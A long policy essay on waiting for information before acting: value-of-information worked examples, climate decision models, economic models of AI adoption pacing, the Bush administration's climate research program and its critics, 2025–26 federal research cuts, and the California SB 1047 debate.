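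These results show that delay reduces the value of information. A perfect answer today would cut the average cost from 15 to 3, because the government would pay 15 only when the danger was real, so the answer is worth 12. If the answer comes later, when action can prevent only 90% of the harm, it is worth 10. It is worth 4 if action can prevent 60% of the harm and nothing if action can prevent only 40%, even though the research is just as successful in each case.

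Now suppose that late action prevents 60% of the harm but research has only an even chance of delivering in time. If it fails, the government knows no more than it did at the start. Acting then would cost 15, plus an average of 8 for harm it can no longer prevent, so doing nothing is slightly better, at an average cost of 20. Waiting costs an average of 11 if the research succeeds and 20 if it fails, or 15.5 overall, which is more than the 15 it costs to act now. Waiting costs less than acting now only if *q*, the chance that research delivers in time, is above 5/9, or about 56%.

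Suppose the government can also spend 2 on a step that raises *q* to 0.9, such as requiring companies to report their test results. The average cost then falls to 13.9, including the 2, which is lower than the cost of either acting now or simply waiting. The step would be worth taking at any price below 3.1.

| Choice | Harm that late action prevents | Chance of an answer in time | Average cost |
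|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | – | – | 20 |
| Act now | – | – | 15 |
| Wait | 90% | 100% | 5 |
| Wait | 60% | 100% | 11 |
| Wait | 40% | 100% | 15 |
| Wait | 60% | 50% | 15.5 |
| Spend 2 on better research, then wait | 60% | 90% | 13.9 |

Schelling's panel said that people could learn faster than the problem could develop, in effect claiming that *f* and *q* were both high. But *q* was low for climate sensitivity, whose estimated range took four decades to narrow.

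### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a government acts once it knows the danger is real. Governments often don't, so anyone who proposes waiting has to be optimistic about politics as well as science. If there is a 70% chance that research succeeds in time and a 70% chance that the government then acts on it, the chance of both is 49%, which is below the 56% needed to justify waiting in the example.

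The calculation also assumes that none of the 15 spent on acting now can be recovered. If the government could recover 9 of it when research shows the danger to be imaginary, then with an even chance of an answer (*q* = 0.5), acting now would cost 11.4 on average, and the case for acting first would be much stronger. But if new technology brought the cost of late action below about 11.7, waiting would again be the better choice, even with *q* at 0.5.

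The 20% probability of danger is the least certain of these numbers. With *f* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.5, waiting would cost 7.75, about half as much as acting, if a government put the danger at 10%. If it put the danger at 30%, waiting would cost 21.75. People who accept the method can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, and for AI in particular, their estimates of the danger differ by much more than the gap between 10% and 30%.

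Comparing options by their average loss makes a one-in-five chance of losing 100 no worse than a certain loss of 20. That is reasonable for a government that faces many small risks. But if losing 100 would ruin the country, most people would accept a certain loss of more than 20 to avoid that risk.

### What the climate models found

Starting in the early 1990s, economists and climate modelers used estimates of real quantities to study when to wait for information. In their models, a decision-maker chooses a near-term policy, learns the truth about the climate at a later date, and then chooses again.

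*Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (Manne and Richels, 1992) compares early emission cuts to an insurance premium and looks for the cheapest mix of cutting emissions, developing new technology and resolving the scientific uncertainty. In such a model, research and early cuts can partly substitute for each other. The sooner the uncertainty is expected to be resolved, the less a country needs to cut emissions in the meantime.

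In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) compared moderate with aggressive emission cuts for the ten years from 1992, after which governments would choose whatever policy was needed to keep warming within a set limit. Aggressive early cuts were the better choice if the climate proved very sensitive and the limit was tight, while moderate cuts were enough in milder cases. The comparison supported holding off on drastic measures, though both options included some cuts from the start.

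Two of the three, Lempert and Hammitt, later argued that the debate over targets was incomplete. *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (1993) put institutional reform, technical help for developing countries and research on low-emission technology ahead of fixed targets for rich countries. In the terms of the worked example, most of these steps raise *f*, making later action more effective without committing anyone to large cuts first.

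Theorists have asked whether a government that expects to learn more should cut emissions more or less today than one that doesn't. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning suggests that it should cut more, to keep the option of a cooler planet open. Charles Kolstad concluded the opposite for greenhouse gases in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996). In his model, money sunk in pollution controls mattered more than carbon dioxide already in the air, so the prospect of learning justified weaker controls at first.

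A government that learns climate change is worse than expected can cut its emissions, so its past emissions tie its hands only if it later wishes it could emit less than zero. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), by Alistair and David Ulph, showed that the prospect of learning favors lower emissions now when this limit matters, but can favor higher emissions when it doesn't.

In the 1990s the limit seemed remote. Today most scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, which means that their modelers do want emissions to fall below zero. This weakens Kolstad's result as a guide to the present, though it doesn't show that the model was wrong for 1996. Both Kolstad and the Ulphs compared a government that expects to learn with one that doesn't, and even if the first chooses weaker controls, those can still be much stronger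 than none.

Other researchers focused on the worst outcomes. In *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (1996), Gary Yohe found that even a small chance of high climate sensitivity combined with severe damage supported modest early emissions cuts. *To Hedge or Not Against an Uncertain Climate Future?* (2004), by Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger, assumed that governments would learn the true climate sensitivity in 2035 and then adjust their policies. The best policy until then was a tax of about $10 per ton of carbon in 2005, rising to about $33 by 2035. The initial tax would have added two or three cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline. Doing nothing until 2035 risked putting the stricter temperature limits out of reach if sensitivity proved high.

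These models generously assume that the answer arrives on schedule. A model that reveals climate sensitivity in 2035 in effect sets *q* to 1. A more recent text, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), instead models governments as learning gradually. Waiting can then be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth paying more for if learning is slow and the climate could soon cross a dangerous threshold. The models therefore do not support one rule for all cases, but they give little support to doing nothing while research continues.

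### When research leads away from the truth

Research can also produce new technical information that moves scientists' beliefs further from what later turns out to be the right answer. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called this negative learning in a 2008 paper of that name.

The ozone layer is one example. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of roughly 16%. As chemists refined their models, the estimate fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984. The next year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had already dropped by about a third. The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds. A government waiting for better estimates would have grown less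 worried until 1985.

Even unbiased mistakes can make waiting worse than acting now. In the worked example, let *f* be 0.6 and suppose that research always gives an answer, but that the answer is wrong one time in five, whether or not the danger is real. The government then sometimes acts on a false alarm and sometimes ignores a real harm. Waiting costs 15.2 on average, slightly more than acting now. If research were never wrong, waiting would cost 11.

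Negative learning is worse than this, because the people it misleads do not know how often they are wrong. More research also uncovered the mistake about ozone, so negative learning is not an argument against research. But if every study shares the same omission, a falling or narrowing estimate is weak evidence that the danger is small.

### When to regulate AI

Waiting for more information in climate policy meant letting emissions continue, but in most economic models of AI it means postponing the technology. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known, therefore supports restrictions on AI in those models.

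Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so the best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand as confidence grows.

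In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with damages of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8%. With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

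Counterintuitively, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. Private companies would adopt the technology faster than they should because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

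Their result depends on the explicit assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Joshua Gans calls this lab learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He replaces it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI, and discover them sooner the more they use it. Under this assumption, slowing adoption also slows learning about its harms.

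An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 in each period. On average it does slightly more harm than good, so a government that expected to learn nothing would not allow it. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and half use has a 50% chance of revealing it. The table gives the average total over both periods.

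| First period | If use can be undone | If use cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| No use, and no learning | 0 | 0 |
| No use, while laboratories catch half of real harms | 3 | 3 |
| Half use | 2.75 | 1 |
| Full use | 6 | −1 |

If people can stop using AI once they discover the harm, full use is the best choice by far, even for a government that starts out pessimistic, because the small expected loss in the first period buys knowledge that is worth more in the second. Waiting for laboratory tests would do as well only if the tests caught about 93% of real harms. But full use is the worst choice if people cannot stop, and waiting for even a mediocre laboratory is then better than learning from use.

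The strongest economic argument against holding AI back until its risks are understood is that laboratory tests cannot show harms that depend on how people respond. For example, they could not show how chatbots would affect homework, because students and teachers were going to change their behavior. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best where their conditions match those outside, as they often do for drugs or building materials.

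The argument works poorly for other harms. It depends on the warning arriving while people can still retreat, but the first clear sign of a large-scale loss of control might be the loss itself. Retreat may also become difficult within months. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, whereas adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's example is gradual and takes decades. And unless someone is watching for harm, learning by doing is no reason to allow use, because a government that collects no evidence accepts the risk without gaining the information that was supposed to justify it.

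Gans's argument supports preparing to limit the damage once a harm appears, so it isn't a case against all regulation. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), a companion paper, finds that in many scenarios making developers liable after the fact works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets the evidence come in first, but it deters little if the damage is more than a company could pay.

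In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and that nobody can scale back down. The regulator doesn't know what the company has privately learned, and the company cares too little about harm to others. They prove that the best safeguard against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Of the policies that protect equally well against the worst case, this cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. A company with worrying private information can still go slower than the cap. An earlier version of the idea, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), paired a tax on risky research with a fixed quota on experiments.

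Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained is good evidence for learning by doing. The absence of harm is weaker evidence about whether the letter was reasonable in March 2023, since a danger with a one-in-five chance of occurring would probably not have occurred. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem also doesn't determine where the cap should be, and they leave that to public debate.

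All these models treat delay mainly as a way to learn whether AI is dangerous. Delay can also give people time to make it safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how long that would take if a government also wanted to stay ahead of a foreign rival. In Gan's model, the government promises to keep the monthly chance of a catastrophic loss of control below roughly 1% and to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months.

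Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario rather than as estimates. Without protection, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to that research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the permitted delay brings the total to 30. If safety research proved less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could both meet the ceiling and stay within the permitted delay.

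One plan is to do the safety research first and develop the technology afterward. Computing power quadruples every year, which offsets part of the loss from the delay. A company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest safety research productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can keep both promises with 7.5 months of research at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

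Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the regulator has to promise a schedule before knowing whether it can be met. Better evidence would show how short the delay could safely be, but people can get that evidence only by doing safety research and checking how far it reduces the danger. A pause in which companies used all their computing power to serve customers would provide neither the evidence nor the protection.

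## The US climate research program of 2001 and 2002

In the 1980s the Reagan administration said carbon dioxide needed more study while trying to cut the research. President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, also declined to limit emissions, but his administration spent about $1.7 billion a year on climate research. His program is therefore a better test of whether funding research leads to a decision.

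### The 1990 Act and the Kyoto Protocol

Much of the research was already under way. In 1990 Bush's father, President George H. W. Bush, signed the Global Change Research Act, which set up the US Global Change Research Program to coordinate research on climate and the environment across federal agencies. The program has no control over their budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), the law requires the program to publish a research plan every ten years, update it every three, and report to Congress annually. At least every four years, the program must also assess the effects of global change and discuss the remaining scientific uncertainties. It published the first such assessment, now called a National Climate Assessment, in 2000.

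The law doesn't require a government to act on an assessment. But the four-year deadline makes it harder to postpone a decision indefinitely by saying the results aren't in yet, because officials have to publish what scientists know so far.

Limits on emissions had much less support in Congress. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to cut emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level for the years 2008 to 2012. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. In March 2001 Bush told senators that he opposed the protocol for much the same reasons. He also dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. His main reason was the price of electricity, but he added that scientific knowledge of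 the causes of climate change and its solutions was incomplete.

### What the Academy told the White House

In May 2001 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences where climate science was most and least certain, and gave it less than a month to answer. The Academy's committee of eleven scientists included James Hansen, who had warned Congress about global warming in 1988, and Richard Lindzen, a well-known skeptic of large warming. The committee agreed in the National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001) that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that temperatures were rising. It thought people had likely caused most of the recent change but could not rule out a significant natural contribution.

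The committee called estimates of future warming tentative and said that later research might raise or lower them. Narrowing the range would require major advances in understanding both what determines the amount of greenhouse gases and airborne particles in the atmosphere and the feedbacks that determine climate sensitivity.

The White House had not asked for policy advice, and the committee gave none, but it did write that policy decisions made "now and in the longer-term future" would influence how much damage people and ecosystems suffered later in the century. James Mahoney, the director of Bush's research program, left out that sentence, the one most relevant to whether to wait, when he quoted the committee to the Senate in January 2003. One of the quotations in *Testimony of James R. Mahoney* (2003) begins with the next sentence, which explains why the estimates are tentative. Mahoney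 quoted accurately and included the finding that people were probably responsible for most of the warming, but three of his four passages dealt with uncertainty.

Bush responded to the committee in a speech on 11 June 2001, which AIP's *President Bush’s Remarks, Report on Climate Change* (2001) summarizes. He accepted that the Earth was warming and that the Academy attributed this largely to human activity. He then listed unknowns, including how much natural fluctuations had contributed and what level of warming would be dangerous. He called the Kyoto Protocol "fatally flawed" because it exempted China and India and set arbitrary targets. In its place, he announced the US Climate Change Research Initiative and a parallel program to develop technology.

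Research could not have answered all of these objections. Better climate models would not have changed the protocol's exemption for China. Scientists can estimate what another two degrees would do to harvests, but whether that much warming counts as dangerous depends partly on how much harm people are willing to accept.

### What the program set out to learn

In February 2002 Bush put a cabinet-level committee in charge of climate science and technology. Under it he created the Climate Change Science Program, which joined his initiative to the research program that Congress had set up in 1990. Thirteen agencies took part. The new program's draft *Strategic Plan for the Climate Change Science Program* (2002), released in November, called for the older program to continue its long-term research and for the initiative to produce results useful to policymakers within two to four years. More than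 a thousand people discussed the draft at a workshop the next month, and the final plan came out in July 2003.

The plan gave priority to three scientific uncertainties: how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, how airborne particles affect temperature, and how strongly feedbacks amplify warming. Four of its five broad goals were to learn more about past and present climate, understand what was changing it, reduce the uncertainty in projections, and find out how well nature and society could adapt. The fifth was to work out how people could use this knowledge to manage the risks.

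Charney's group and the Nierenberg committee had already struggled with some of these questions. The uncertainty that Nordhaus and Yohe had ranked first was how easily economies could replace fossil fuels, and it belonged mostly to the technology side of Bush's program.

Mahoney said the program would also answer "if..., then..." questions about policy, such as what would happen to the climate if emissions followed a given path. The answers would have helped a government choose between policies, but providing them did not commit the government to adopt a particular policy if scientists found a particular result. Officials said explicitly that they were publishing a research plan, not a policy document.

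### The emissions target

In February 2002 Bush also set a target of cutting US greenhouse gas intensity, the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per dollar of economic output, by 18% in ten years. He relied mainly on voluntary measures and new technology to meet it.

Total emissions are intensity multiplied by output, so an 18% cut in intensity over the decade would lower emissions only if output grew by less than 22%, or about 2% a year. If the economy had grown by 3% a year, the country could have met the target while emitting 10% more in 2012 than in 2002. Intensity had also been falling for decades, and government forecasters expected a further drop of about 14% with no new policy. Meeting the target would have left 2012 emissions only about 5% below what this forecast implied. The country beat the target, partly because of the 2008 recession and a switch from coal to cheap natural gas.

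Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham defended this approach at the December 2002 workshop. In a speech that AIP's *Administration Seeking Comments on Climate Change Plan* (2002) quotes, he described taxing or outlawing sources of greenhouse gases as draconian. He said developing science and technology was the only way to deal with emissions while maintaining economic growth.

This resembles Robert Lempert and James Hammitt's 1993 advice to use the time before large emissions cuts to make later action cheaper and more effective. New technology can do that, but someone still has to decide when to make the cuts. Mahoney told the Senate that stabilizing and then reducing emissions, "if found necessary", would require major new technologies, but he did not say what finding would make it necessary.

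### The charge of delay

Critics thought the research plan was a substitute for an emissions policy. When the final version appeared, Daniel Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called it a "distraction" from the failure to curb greenhouse gases. Representative Mark Udall, a Democrat from Colorado, called starting over "only a stalling tactic". Physics Today's *Bush Team Unveils 10-year Climate Change Research Plan* (2003) notes that such critics objected more to the plan's omissions than to its contents.

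In February 2003 an Academy committee had already criticized the draft on different grounds, reporting that it lacked most of the basic elements of a strategic plan, including clear goals, priorities and a timetable. This was a complaint about management, but it also bears on the charge of delay, because without a timetable or measures of progress nobody can tell when researchers have learned enough.

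In a 2002 memo written outside the program and leaked the following year, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians to keep making the lack of scientific certainty "a primary issue in the debate". Luntz thought that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe that scientists had settled the question, and he warned that the scientific debate was closing against his party. He also recommended stressing the importance of acting only with all the facts in hand, which no research program could provide. The memo is good evidence of how some Republicans meant to use uncertainty, but weak evidence of why Bush started the program, which he had announced a year earlier. In 2019 Luntz told a group of senators that he had been wrong.

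White House edits to scientific documents are more direct evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Climate Change Research Distorted and Suppressed* (2005) comes from an advocacy group, but it draws on internal memos and reporting by The New York Times. In 2003 White House officials told the EPA to remove from the climate section of a report any reference to the Academy's 2001 findings, which the White House had requested. They also demanded many added qualifiers, such as "potentially" and "may", which according to an EPA memo would have created uncertainty where there was essentially none. EPA staff dropped the section rather than publish it in that form.

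Philip Cooney, the chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, edited several of the research program's reports in 2002 and 2003. He was a lawyer with no scientific training who had led the oil industry's campaign against greenhouse gas limits while at the American Petroleum Institute. He inserted the word "extremely" in a sentence about how difficult it was to attribute ecological changes to the climate. He deleted a paragraph on shrinking glaciers and snowpack, writing in the margin that it was "straying from research strategy into speculative findings/musings". In 2007 a House committee with a Democratic majority counted at least 294 changes to the strategic plan by Cooney and his colleagues that played up uncertainty or downplayed the human role in climate change.

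The White House replied that political appointees normally edit such documents. Cooney told Congress that he had relied on the Academy's 2001 report, which did stress the uncertainties. But a research program can end a period of waiting only if it honestly reports how much uncertainty remains. If officials can put uncertainty back into its reports, the claim that too little is known will look true no matter how much scientists learn.

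Rick Piltz, a senior associate in the program's coordinating office, resigned in March 2005, accusing political appointees of impeding honest communication about climate science. His lawyers gave the edited documents to The New York Times, which published the story that June. Cooney resigned two days later, and ExxonMobil announced within days that it had hired him.

The overdue National Climate Assessment is the simplest evidence of delay, because the law set a deadline for it. The second assessment was due in 2004, but the administration planned to publish 21 separate reports on narrower topics instead. Environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had broken the 1990 Act and ordered it to produce an assessment by the end of May 2008. The government complied, four years late and, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025), only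 because of the lawsuit.

### The defense

In an interview for The Washington Times, Kambayashi (2003) asked Mahoney about critics who said the program's purpose was to delay. Mahoney answered that no serious critic should call it "an excuse for delay". He said people would have to live with climate change for many decades and it would be foolish to stop investigating it. He also said that he had a very high regard for the IPCC's work and that the United States was more active in climate research than ever.

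The budget partly supports this. Bush's officials paid for the research they said they needed, unlike Reagan's, but most of the growth in spending came before they took office. The Congressional Research Service has compiled the inflation-adjusted spending that agencies reported as part of the program set up in 1990.

| Fiscal year | Spending (billions of 2023 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 2.3 |
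| 2010 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 4.2 |

Spending more than doubled in the 1990s and then grew by only about a sixth over the following decade. Officials also often quoted larger totals. Abraham spoke of $4.5 billion a year for work related to climate change, of which only $1.7 billion was for the science program.

The Academy judged the final plan to be better than the draft. In its February 2004 review, described in *Climate change review* (Lorenzetti, 2004), it praised the link between climate research and technology and said the program had set a high standard by seeking so much outside advice. But the reviewers expected the newer research, on ecosystems and people, to be short of money. Sixteen months before Cooney's edits became public, they also warned that having political leaders in management, though useful for securing funds, could discredit the program, and they recommended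 independent oversight.

Each side found support in the review. The George C. Marshall Institute, co-founded by William Nierenberg, took it as confirmation that the White House was committed to meaningful research. Rebecca Eaton of the World Wildlife Fund answered that leaders make decisions under uncertainty every day, and that there was already enough research to justify cutting emissions.

The best evidence for Mahoney's side is that the 21 reports, which came from research critics had called a stalling tactic, helped the next administration regulate emissions. Scientists had completed them all by the time Bush left office in January 2009. President Barack Obama's administration drew on them for its own National Climate Assessment that June. In December the EPA cited them, alongside the work of the IPCC and the Academy, in its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.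 This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and power plants.

The research was genuine, but that doesn't show that waiting for it was justified. The Bush administration could have paid for the same studies while limiting emissions. In 2005 the scientific academies of eleven countries, including the US academy, said the science was already clear enough "to justify nations taking prompt action".

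### What the program had achieved by 2007

At Mahoney's request, an Academy committee led by the atmospheric scientist V. Ramanathan evaluated the program's first four years. *Evaluating Progress of the U.S. CCSP*, which the National Research Council published in September 2007, reported good progress in documenting recent climate change and identifying the human contribution. It also found that scientists understood melting glaciers, retreating sea ice and the direct effect of airborne particles better than before, and that global models had improved.

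The committee found much less progress on anything a decision-maker could use. Regional projections, which matter most to a state water manager or a city, had improved too little. Research on how climate change would affect people received $25 million to $30 million a year, less than 2% of the budget. Of the 21 promised reports, 19 were late and still in production. Only a few small projects worked with the officials who were supposed to use the results.

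The program had mainly improved knowledge of how likely the danger was. It had done far less research on the harm to people, and its models for comparing ways of cutting emissions were still immature. Although the natural science was excellent, a president would have learned little from the program about whether a carbon tax was worth its cost.

The committee partly blamed how the government had organized the program. The director could not move money between agencies, so work progressed fastest where an agency already wanted to do it. Few social scientists held senior positions. The committee also warned that agencies had canceled or delayed important satellite instruments, and called this perhaps the greatest single threat to the program's future. Congress had required a periodic national assessment in 1990. SCNAT's *Restructuring U.S. Federal Climate Research* reports that in 2009 the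 Academy urged the government to begin one and to do more research in support of action.

### Did the answers change policy?

The program did resolve one well-known uncertainty. If greenhouse gases were warming the surface, the air several kilometers above it should have been warming too, but satellites and weather balloons had seemed to show little change there. Skeptics used the mismatch to argue that greenhouse gases were not responsible. In 2006 the program's first completed report traced the mismatch to errors in the data and found that correcting them removed it for the planet as a whole. Chameides (2007), in *What Has the Government's Climate Program Achieved?*, ranked this among the program's most important results, though he worked for an environmental group that thought the program too narrow and too slow.

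The result influenced the IPCC's 2007 report, but the Bush administration kept the same emissions policy, as one would expect if its decision did not depend on the research. Bush's main objections to mandatory limits were their cost and the exemption for China and India. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity, which might have mattered more, had barely narrowed by the time he left office, and no one in his administration had said what level of sensitivity would justify a limit.

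A lawsuit and then an election changed policy. In 2003 the EPA had refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of the uncertainties in the Academy's 2001 report and the research program meant to resolve them. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in April 2007, holding that the agency could not decline to regulate simply because some uncertainty remained. The EPA had to decide whether the gases endangered the public or state that the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgment.

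The ruling replaced an open-ended call for more research with a specific question that the EPA was legally required to answer. The Bush administration left office without answering it, and Obama's EPA answered it within a year. By then the research was useful because it made the endangerment finding easier to defend.

### Federal climate research in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's second administration has opposed climate regulation more strongly than Bush's did, but it has tried to cut climate research instead of expanding it. Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the administration canceled the contract that paid for most of the Global Change Research Program's coordinating staff. Later that month it dismissed the people writing the sixth National Climate Assessment. That summer it removed the fifth, published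 in 2023, from its official website, but Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan* (2026) points readers to a copy.

The administration also asked Congress to abolish the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and end its funding for climate research and laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), Congress moved some programs elsewhere but kept the office and its funding for 2026. The administration made the same request for 2027, and a committee of the Republican-controlled House proposed a cut of only 2%. Therefore, not all opponents of climate regulation want to end climate research.

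In December 2025 the administration moved to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which runs some of the world's main climate models. Daly and Montoya Bryan (2025) reported in *Trump administration moves to dismantle national climate research lab in Colorado* that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called the center one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism". According to Earthjustice's *National Science Foundation and White House Sued*, government documents that emerged in a lawsuit show that officials had decided to eliminate the center's climate modeling and research. A federal judge temporarily blocked the plan in June 2026, but Waldman (2026) cautioned in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* that the damage may already have been done by then. An environmental group filed another suit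 in August.

These cuts are hard to reconcile with a case for prudent waiting, because that case depends on the research. Some of the loss would be permanent, since nobody can later take the measurements a canceled instrument would have taken. But Trump's officials have mostly not argued for waiting. They say they are streamlining agencies or removing politics from science, and they have already decided against regulation, so they don't need to ask for more time.

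Opponents of climate regulation still use scientific doubt. In 2025 the Energy Department published a report by a small group of researchers known for their skepticism. Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment* describes the report as part of the justification for rescinding the 2009 endangerment finding, and notes that several scientific reviews found it misleading. In December 2025 the administration invited the same researchers to write the sixth assessment. In 2026 it put Matthew Wielicki, a former geochemist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem", in charge of the whole program. CWG's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, a draft proposal by skeptics, argues that the fifth assessment violates the 1990 Act and that the government must replace it. Environmental groups had earlier used the same law to force the Bush administration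 to produce an assessment.

In August 2026 Wielicki's program proposed to amend the fifth assessment so that federal agencies would no longer treat its highest-emission scenarios as likely or central. The proposal had a scientific basis, since United Nations scientists had judged a worst-case scenario implausible earlier that year (Frazin, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, 2026). But the program gave the public only 15 days to comment on changes to a 2,000-page document and did not say who had written them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026).

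The climate scientist Bob Kopp agreed that the highest scenarios do not describe the expected future. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), he nevertheless asked the program to withdraw the whole amendment and consider the question in the sixth assessment, with proper peer review. This time, a critic of the administration wanted the government to study the question first. The 1990 Act sets a 2027 deadline for the sixth assessment, but its authors will now be people the administration has chosen.

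## Demands that AI policy rest on evidence

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill to prevent kinds of AI disasters that had never happened. Many opponents agreed that AI might become dangerous but said there was too little evidence to justify the bill. The governor vetoed it, and the argument spread. Evidence-based AI policy is the position that binding AI rules, especially costly ones, should rest on strong scientific evidence of risk. Its supporters disagree about which rules are costly and what counts as evidence.

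### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), whose full text appears in AGORA, required a developer to write a safety plan before training a frontier model, protect the model from theft and make sure it could be shut down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours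 to report a safety incident to the state.

Most of these duties concerned how companies worked, but the bill also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could reach $10 million.

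*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called California's SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill.

### The letters and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. The bill also relied on tests and standards that did not exist yet. She supported its protections for whistleblowers but urged the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration". She did not say how long the study should take or what it would have to find.

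Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological and other weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Specialists who had tested recent models thought the models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level. The largest companies had already promised the White House and governments at a summit in Seoul that they would do this kind of testing. Wiener added that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would never pass a law.

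Lofgren had complained that nobody had shown the danger to be real and that nobody could reliably test for it. On the first point, Wiener's evidence consisted of expert judgments and the companies' own warnings, which carry some weight but don't record any actual harm. The second point is a serious objection to penalizing companies for releasing a dangerous model, because a company might not know whether it was complying, but it is a weak objection to making them test their models and publish the results, since that is how better tests get made.

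On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California took their case to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they stressed the likely effect on open-source software and thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did. After the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told its speaker that there was still no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law". However, they welcomed the bill's new public reporting duties, which they thought would make the risks of frontier systems clearer. In effect, they wanted stronger evidence for the bill's restrictions than for the parts that would produce information.

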